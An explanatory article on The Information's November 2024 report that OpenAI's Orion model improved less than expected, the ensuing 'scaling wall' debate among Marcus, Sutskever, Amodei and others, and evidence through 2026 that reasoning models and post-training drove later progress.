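# The Information's November 2024 report that OpenAI's GPT improvements were slowing

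## What The Information reported about Orion

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information published an article about Orion, the large language model that OpenAI was preparing as the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI employees had told the site's reporters that Orion was better than GPT-4, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. For several years, developers had improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. The article raised the possibility that this approach was producing smaller gains than before. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports that also covered other companies, and a debate began over whether AI had reached a "scaling wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February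 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### Pretraining, post-training and the scaling law

Companies build a model such as GPT-4 in two phases. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both phases and reports that the GPT-4 base model did as well on average as the post-trained model on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. This matters for the Orion story because it means that improvements from one GPT to the next came largely from pretraining.

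Researchers track pretraining by the model's loss, where lower is better. To calculate it, they run the model on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). At one in eight, the loss would be about 2.1.

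Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and computing power grew. A common way to write such a scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect language model would have because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. The constant A sets the size of the gap between L and E, and the exponent α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. The law is fitted to experiments and isn't guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slope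 can differ between training regimes.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated a small exponent for compute, about 0.05, in a version of the formula without the floor E. At that value, each 11% cut in loss takes about ten times as much compute. Diminishing returns are thus part of the law, and *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) adds that the curve flattens further as the loss nears its floor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues on these grounds that the scaling curves show how much compute progress requires. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, but each further gain in quality still takes exponentially more.

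The labs expected each larger GPT to be much better partly because loss had kept following the scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. Later, shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss with high accuracy by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

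The expectation of another great leap rested on a well-tested law about loss and, at least as much, on extrapolation from people's experience of the last leap. GPT-3.5, the model that first powered ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. The gains were uneven, with the two models getting identical scores on the writing section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. No formula converts a model's loss into a bar exam score. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval from much smaller models, but it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

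### The article, claim by claim

Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote the article, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". Only its first two paragraphs are outside The Information's paywall. These describe soaring use of AI products, an apparent slowdown in the improvement of the underlying language models, new techniques OpenAI is devising to compensate, and changes Google is making after similar trouble. They don't mention Orion. The claims about Orion reached the wider public through other outlets' quotations and summaries, and the account below relies on those.

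The Information reported that in May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that Orion, then in training, would likely be significantly better than the company's last flagship model, released a year earlier. Employees who later used or tested Orion said it performed better than its predecessors, but they described the improvement as "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as quoted by Digital Trends.

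Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks. One employee said it did better on language tasks but "may not outperform previous models at tasks such as coding", a line that Dataconomy reproduces. Later retellings often stated the coding claim as fact, but The Information attributed it to one employee and qualified it with "may". Orion might also cost more to run in OpenAI's data centres than other recent models, which would make a modest gain harder to justify.

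The article cited a "dwindling supply of high-quality text and other data" as an explanation. This fits the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably only if model size and data grow together. A model eight times as large needs roughly five times the data, and if the data stays fixed, the returns to size shrink. A lab that runs short of good text can keep buying compute, but it will gain less from it than the curve for ample data would predict.

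OpenAI's response included a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving models as new training data ran low, according to TechCrunch's same-day summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* names the team's leader, Nick Ryder. One remedy was synthetic data, which is training data generated by other AI models. Orion had already trained in part on output from GPT-4 and from o1, OpenAI's model built to reason at length before answering. An employee worried that Orion might come to resemble those older models in certain respects. The Batch's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains, Real-Time Video Generation, China AI Chips Blocked* presents this worry as a finding by OpenAI that synthetic data had made Orion too much like earlier models.

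The other remedy was more work after pretraining. Data Phoenix mentions improvements based on human feedback, and a later newsletter from The Information explains that large numbers of people rate a model's answers to steer it towards better ones. On 31 October, Altman told a Reddit user who asked about GPT-5 that OpenAI was prioritising o1 and its successors. In another follow-up for The Information, Efrati interpreted this as a consequence of the slowdown in GPT improvements, and thought that OpenAI might release Orion under the "o" name instead.

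Secondhand accounts of the article differ on how early in training Orion matched GPT-4. Dataconomy wrote on 12 November that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, while The Batch put the point at one-quarter. Both attribute the figure to unnamed OpenAI staff, and neither quotes The Information's own sentence. The 20% figure seems more reliable, since Dataconomy was retelling The Information's article three days after it appeared, whereas The Batch was condensing reports from several publications. The difference has little effect on estimates of how much Orion had left to gain. If Orion matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training, the rest of the run multiplied its compute by five, which would lower the loss by roughly another 8% on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. If it took a quarter, the reduction would be about 7%. These estimates are only a rough guide, because a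 model partway through a run is not equivalent to a finished model trained with the same compute. Dataconomy also added its own interpretation that the remaining 80% of training was unlikely to bring significant advances. Under a power law, one would expect a larger run to reach GPT-4's level early and then improve more slowly.

### The accounts from Reuters and Bloomberg

*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), published by Reuters on 11 November, cited three people with knowledge of private matters who described delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to surpass GPT-4. The story does not mention Orion. It is best known for a statement by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Its reporting on the causes of delay is more mixed and has had less attention. Hu and Tong listed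 the exhaustion of easily accessible data, but also hardware failures in runs that use hundreds of chips at once, electricity shortages, and runs that last several months, with researchers possibly not learning how good a model is until the end. Hardware failures and electricity shortages would delay a model even if the scaling law held perfectly.

Two days later, Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love reported for Bloomberg on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a story that NDTV and TechCentral republished. Two people told them that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted and that it did poorly on coding questions it had not trained on, in part because it lacked enough coding data. Three people said that an upcoming version of Gemini, Google's flagship model, was falling short of internal expectations. The Information had a similar account of Gemini from one employee.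 Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. One person said that the model did better on evaluations than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost.

NDTV's text dates Orion's weakness in coding to "late summer", a detail missing from TechCentral's. The date matters because OpenAI finished the initial round of training in September, so the people Bloomberg spoke to may have been describing a model still in pretraining.

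The Information's sources compared Orion's gain with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's compared it with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was already an improvement on GPT-3, so Bloomberg's step is smaller, and falling short of it is more damaging. It is also the step for which OpenAI had published bar exam, MMLU and HumanEval scores. However, Bloomberg's sources measured Orion from OpenAI's "existing models", which had received more than a year of updates since GPT-4 came out, and a higher starting point makes any new model look like less of an advance. Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* mistakenly described Bloomberg's comparison as one with GPT-3.

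### The evidence and the three claims

All of this came from unnamed employees giving their impressions of a model that OpenAI had not finished. No benchmark score, loss figure or compute total for Orion was public, and OpenAI declined to comment to both Reuters and Bloomberg. Three newsrooms heard similar things within a week, which is some evidence, though outsiders can't tell whether they had the same sources. The employees were also judging Orion against hopes that Altman had raised in May, so their disappointment reflected those hopes as well as the model.

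It is harder to judge how much allowance to make for Orion being unfinished. Bloomberg reported that it was still going through months of post-training. Post-training had barely changed GPT-4's average exam results, which suggests that the methods of 2023 would not have turned a disappointing base model into an impressive one. In November 2024, it was still unclear whether newer methods could.

Three claims were in circulation by the middle of that month, and commentators soon ran them together:

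1. Orion was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been.
2. Larger pretraining was giving diminishing returns.
3. AI progress as a whole was stalling.

The employees' accounts are direct evidence about the first claim only. Orion might have disappointed for reasons specific to that model, such as too little code in its training data, but the reports on Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus made a common cause more plausible.

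The second claim is ambiguous. It may mean that each gain now required far more compute than the last, which the scaling law had implied since 2020. Or it may mean that models were performing worse than the law predicted, but showing that would have required publishing Orion's loss and compute. A third possibility, which the news stories did not distinguish from the other two, is that the loss fell as the law predicted but the lower loss was less useful to users than it had been at GPT-4.

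The third claim also assumes that labs had no other way to improve their models, but the article's open paragraphs describe OpenAI's search for new techniques. Even so, The Information used the phrase "AI Slowdown" in the headline of its own report on Gemini. The Decoder wrote that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling, and Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* cited the same reports and discussed the possible deflation of an AI bubble. The Batch and the think tank CFG distinguished between the claims. The Batch allowed that the power-law curves might be flattening but saw no slowdown in overall progress. CFG wrote that if pretraining gains were indeed diminishing, companies would have to find new ways to turn compute into better models, and the pace of progress would become less certain.

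## The case for a scaling wall and the replies from the labs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, had been predicting a slowdown since March 2022, when he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". On the day The Information's story appeared, Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that large language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, as he had warned. His evidence was thin, since it consisted of a post on X by Amir Efrati, one of the story's reporters, and a podcast remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, rather than measurements. Andreessen had complained that adding graphics chips at the same rate no longer brought the same gains in intelligence.

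Marcus used "scaling" to mean adding data and compute without fundamentally changing a model's architecture. He argued in 2022 that scaling would never eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or teach models to handle abstractions, because a system built on the statistics of language has no explicit representation of facts to reason over. That argument could be right even if loss kept falling as predicted, because it concerns which errors remain.

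Marcus added the claim about diminishing returns in April 2024. The business professor Ethan Mollick had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick relied on showed instead that models needed less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. The objection was fair, because reaching the same level with less compute is different from reaching a higher one.

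Marcus argued that Orion showed GPT improvements slowing, that scaling up pretraining was bringing smaller gains, and that language models might never live up to the previous year's expectations. But he also thought researchers could achieve trustworthy AI if they rethought their approach. His reputation was at stake, and he was selling books that made the same case. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Yann LeCun had all publicly dismissed or mocked his 2022 article.

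Ilya Sutskever's dissent carried more weight because he had been an early champion of scaling. The famous word "plateaued" is Hu and Tong's paraphrase, and their direct quotes from him are milder. He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery", and that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever. He had earlier complained that everyone invokes the scaling hypothesis without asking what they are scaling, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever predicts a new AI "age of discovery"*.

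Sutskever gave his reasons on 13 December 2024 at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, while accepting an award for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. He said pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while data does not: "we have but one internet" (Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024)). The blogger xiyuanyang-code, in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, reprints a transcript in which Sutskever calls data the fossil fuel of AI and lists what people were trying next: agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers. He rejected the idea that AI was stalling, and ended by predicting superintelligence.

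Sutskever too had an interest. His new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had far less money than its competitors, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter. If the largest pretraining run no longer produces the best model, a small lab looks like a better investment. On the other hand, Sutskever was abandoning the position that had made his name, and he had worked at OpenAI until May 2024.

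### The argument from compute and data

The argument for a scaling wall is roughly that each gain from pretraining takes exponentially more compute, and that the extra compute is fully useful only if the training data grows with it. Good human text is finite, and on this argument synthetic data can't fill the gap, because a model trained on the output of older models comes to resemble them.

Nobody in the dispute contested the point about compute, which follows from the scaling law itself and implies a limit on budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the coming years, according to NDTV. If compute also rose a thousandfold, loss would fall by about 29% under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, asked an audience in October 2024 whether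 anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that the paradigm breaks down at some point.

The standard estimate of the supply of text comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They multiplied the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page to get about 510 trillion tokens. They then reduced this total because only 10% to 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on without much loss of performance. Finally, they multiplied the stock by up to five because training on the same text several times still helps.

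Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand grows thirtyfold in just under four years and meets the supply of text in 2028. Their 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The date moves earlier if developers "overtrain", which means giving a smaller model more text than is efficient for training so that it's cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

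This estimate fits Sutskever's prediction better than it fits the disappointments of 2024. If the largest known training sets used about a thirtieth of the usable text, a general shortage can't easily explain why Orion fell short, but a shortage of particular kinds of text might. Dylan Patel and his colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis thought that labs had exhausted textbooks and documentation and that most of the remaining text was of lower quality (Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*). Bloomberg's sources similarly described a shortage of code.

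In 2022 the Epoch researchers had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They pushed the date back to 2028 after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, and that repeating data did little harm. They also didn't expect progress to stop when the text ran out. Training larger models on the same text could still deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more compute before the gains levelled off, and they expected new sources and methods to be found.

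The worry about synthetic data is plausible. A model prompted to write new text mostly produces variations on its training data, so its successor learns little from each additional token. Lila Tretikov, a former deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, told Bloomberg that data was easy to generate in quantity, but that unique, high-quality data was hard to get without human guidance, especially for language.

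The worry is weakest where a computer can check the answer. Patel and colleagues describe rejection sampling, in which a model writes many candidate solutions to a programming task and only those that pass automated tests go into the training set. The tests add information that the older model didn't have. Essays have no comparable test, and Villalobos and colleagues judged in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. Orion's reported weakness at coding is therefore a little odd as evidence for a wall, since synthetic data works best for code.

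Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that pretraining on human text will slow down, probably by the early 2030s. Unlike Sutskever, Marcus came close to assuming that labs had no other productive use for compute.

### Altman, Amodei and the missing Claude model

Altman replied on X on 14 November that "there is no wall". Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) described the post as an apparent response to the reports about Orion, and noted that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the month before. Altman gave no argument and didn't specify which wall he meant. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole read the post as a prediction that AI would keep advancing towards superhuman ability (*AI Quotation of the Year*, 2024). On that reading, Altman denied that progress was stalling but left open whether Orion had disappointed or pretraining had slowed. Marcus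 responded the same day by asking where GPT-5 was.

In October 2024, before The Information's article, Altman dismissed a story about Orion as "fake news out of control". Android Authority's *A powerful AI model coming soon?* (2024) explains that he was responding to a report by The Verge that OpenAI would launch the model to partners by December. His comment is not evidence of how good Orion was.

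Amodei gave a fuller answer in a five-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 11 November, to which Anthropic referred Bloomberg's reporters. He said that scaling laws are empirical regularities, "not laws of the universe", and that he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. In the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled earlier objections, including that models would master syntax but never meaning, and said that each time, either researchers found a way round the problem or further scaling solved it. He admitted that "nothing but inductive inference" supports expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten.

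Amodei accepted much of the argument from data. He compared scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients (bigger networks, more data and longer training) that stops when any one runs out, and he agreed that much of the internet is repetitive or worthless. But he bet that labs would make up the shortfall with synthetic data or reasoning models. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so this precedent is more reassuring for mathematics and code than for most uses of language.

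As evidence of continuing progress, Amodei cited SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks on which the best score had risen from 3% or 4% to about 50% in ten months. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 50%, is smaller than Opus, the top of Anthropic's range. The rise is therefore strong evidence against a general stall, but it doesn't show that larger models were worth their cost. Amodei also had a large commercial stake in the answer, since he expected AI companies to be seeking $100 billion computing clusters by 2027.

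By October 2024, observers had noticed that Anthropic's website no longer listed its larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, as "coming soon". A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to list only available models. Amodei said that there would be an Opus 3.5 at some point, but would not give a date.

In December, Patel and colleagues contradicted Bloomberg's report that Anthropic's 3.5 Opus had disappointed. They said that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it had scaled as expected. Anthropic then used it internally to write synthetic data and to score the answers of the smaller 3.5 Sonnet during reinforcement learning. Sonnet improved a great deal but cost about the same to run, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to sell the more expensive Opus.

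The two accounts conflict over whether 3.5 Opus improved as much as its size warranted, and outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic published no scores for the model. Both accounts agree that it wasn't worth its running costs as a product, but that could be true even if it improved exactly as scaling laws predict. If Patel and colleagues are right, part of the benefit of a large pretraining run shows up in the scores of a smaller model, which makes it harder to judge pretraining by the models on sale.

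SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI and chip industries, and its article dismissed the talk of a wall as fear and doubt spread by part-time commentators. The article cited spending, such as Amazon's preparation of 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated $6.5 billion, but spending shows what executives believed and is weak evidence that they were right. Its main analogy was to processors, whose clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s while computers kept improving because designers turned to multiple cores. That analogy leaves open the possibility that pretraining could slow while AI sped ahead.

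### Slower pretraining, continued progress

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made that concession openly in December 2024. He wrote that the talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought it was false in a larger sense, because the techniques behind o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, meant that scaling now took place both in training and while a model answered. If anything, he thought, the scaling curve had steepened. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced the passage. Clark had the same financial interest in optimism as Amodei, so his admission about larger models is more credible than his reassurance about scaling overall.

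The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar view in November. His best guess was that pure scaling was hitting a wall, but that progress remained rapid because companies were developing other methods, beginning with o1. He was less sure than Clark and thought there was a substantial chance that progress would become much harder.

Lovely accepted that returns to pretraining were levelling off, but distinguished this from deep learning as a whole hitting a wall. In June 2024 he had predicted, based partly on rumours from people in the labs, that the next generation of models would be a smaller jump than GPT-4 had been. He expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years, and he doubted that o1's approach would be affordable. OpenAI charged developers six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Neither Mowshowitz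 nor Lovely ran an AI company, but both had audiences to keep, and Lovely was writing a book about the race to superintelligence.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, belongs in this group too. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon reports that he said in December that the low-hanging fruit was gone. That concedes that gains were getting harder to find but does not say they had ended. The view also suited Pichai, since Google's next Gemini model was reportedly behind expectations. The newsletter tries to reconcile the camps by suggesting that pretraining loss was still falling but users had trouble seeing the improvement, partly because models already scored near the top of the usual tests. It gives no loss figures to support this.

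### Later statements

On 13 February 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Marcus published *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (Marcus, 2025). He treated the continued absence of GPT-5 as the clearest evidence, since OpenAI had billions of dollars and every reason to build it. He described scaling laws as empirical generalisations rather than physical laws. Amodei had said nearly the same in November, but bet that scaling would continue to work. Six days later, in an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus argued that the industry's groupthink was weakening. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, which ended the absence he had cited but could not refute his claim about pure scaling, because a new model's gains may come from other methods.

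Sutskever had moved further from the industry's approach by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. According to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, he thought that labs were tuning models to do well on evaluations and that the resulting systems were less reliable elsewhere. He expected the field to need new ways of learning, closer to how people learn and needing far fewer examples, but he offered no detailed plan. This brought him close to Marcus's view that language models need more than scale, which was also the premise of SSI's bet on research over compute.

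Amodei continued to defend scaling in a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that reinforcement learning now scaled in a similar way. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI's cognitive abilities had increased smoothly despite swings in public mood. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, objects that this reinterprets scaling laws much as the chip industry reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. The objection is a good one, because if "scaling" covers every method that turns compute into better models, a slowdown in any single method can never count against it.

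These positions differ on two factual questions. The first is whether test-time compute, which a model uses while it answers, can supply the gains that larger pretraining was failing to deliver. If it can, Marcus's broader forecast fails even if he and Sutskever were right about pretraining. The second is whether larger pretraining had stopped producing gains. Sutskever's reported plateau and Amodei's continuing gains can't both describe the same curve, and in late 2024 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the loss figures that would show which account was right.

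## Whether reasoning at test time could replace larger pretraining

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, two months before The Information's article. The model was trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. If using more compute at test time could replace a much larger pretraining run, Orion's disappointing results would matter far less for the future of AI.

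### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary base model. OpenAI keeps its training method secret, but the best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that it combines reinforcement learning on problems a computer can grade with fine-tuning on high-quality data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same maths problem or programming task many times, each time writing a chain of reasoning and then an answer. A program checks the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make chains like the successful ones more likely and chains like the failures less likely.

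In a common version of the method, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two attempts in ten succeed. The average is 0.2, so each success counts as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2. If all ten fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs problems the model can already solve occasionally, which is one reason a good base model remains valuable to a lab that has moved its effort to reasoning.

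During training, habits such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach become more common because they lead to correct answers more often, so developers don't have to specify how the model should reason. The trained model tends to write longer chains of reasoning for harder questions, and every extra token costs money.

OpenAI published a chart with o1 that plots its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students. One half of the chart varies the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other half varies the compute used to answer. Both have logarithmic axes, and in both the points lie close to a straight line:

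accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(C)

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) reports that 100 times as much test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, an answer that cost one cent at 20% accuracy would cost ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The gains have to slow eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%, and Ord takes the steady stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

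Test-time compute has steeply diminishing returns, much like pretraining. But a lab must pay for a larger pretraining run before anyone can use the model, whereas a user can buy extra reasoning for a single hard question.

Noam Brown used poker to suggest how much pretraining could be replaced by reasoning at test time. According to Hu and Tong, he said at a conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program think about a hand for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a favourable case because the rules are fixed and a program can calculate what each line of play would win, which is true of few uses of language.

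### The benchmark record since 2024

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took about a thousand times as much computation.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a week after Sutskever's talk about the end of pretraining. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Scores had risen from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Willison quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, calling this a step change, though o3 had trained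 on the test's public practice puzzles. The extra compute roughly halved the error rate, but if the cost rose in proportion to compute, it could have reached $1.7 million.

OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. *o3 oh my* reports that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which o1 scored 78%.

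Models have since come close to the maximum score on these tests. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of that year. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first ARC test, o3 scored 3% in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

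That record is hard to reconcile with the forecast that progress would stall. But it doesn't show how much of the progress came from reasoning, because the newest models also have better base models. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). A fairer test of reasoning's contribution compares models whose pretraining was about equally good.

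### Models with the same pretraining loss

Such a comparison became possible in late 2026, after OpenAI published loss figures for its past models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, and compares OpenAI's losses with capability scores, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates.

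The scores come from AECI, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes as an internal Anthropic measure. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gives slightly different numbers. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI (Anthropic) | ECI (Epoch AI, September 2026 version) |
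|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch's, with almost no change in loss. It also beat GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137 on AECI. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added reasoning, had nearly identical losses and AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

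Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. "Much" seems right, rather than "all", because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, a later model without reasoning that scores 137.5 on the September 2026 ECI. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns of this possibility. In that case, only about half of the 18-point gain came after GPT-4.1, and the rest would reflect other improvements that barely changed the loss. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is cleaner evidence because the two models' losses match to three decimal places, yet o1 scored about 14 points higher on ECI.

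The trend over time supports the same conclusion. In the September 2026 version of the index, Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 took seven months, but would have taken more than two years at the slower rate. However, the two trends cover different periods. The trend for reasoning models starts in September 2024, while the most recent record among other models is GPT-4.5's, from February 2025.

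The rate was already high before 2026, so better pretraining that year can't explain the faster rate. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 18 points, or about 15 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

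The date of the speed-up is less certain than its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses another version of the index and dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found that the 2024 break was specifically in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was later to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If reasoning caused these jumps, one would expect them to be similar in size but staggered. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation requires that it scaled up the method only some months later.

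### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's choices suggest that reasoning was the better investment in 2025. Each earlier GPT had used more training compute than the one before, with an increase of around 100 times from one whole-numbered version to the next. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

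Before reasoning models, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. It estimates that the new reasoning techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. A lab could then match the $202 million model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. It could also improve the model further at little cost, since tripling the post-training budget would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling a $200 million pretraining budget.

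The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training a model of that size would have needed more experiments, more graded problems and more time than OpenAI could spare, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers waiting for GPT-5. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

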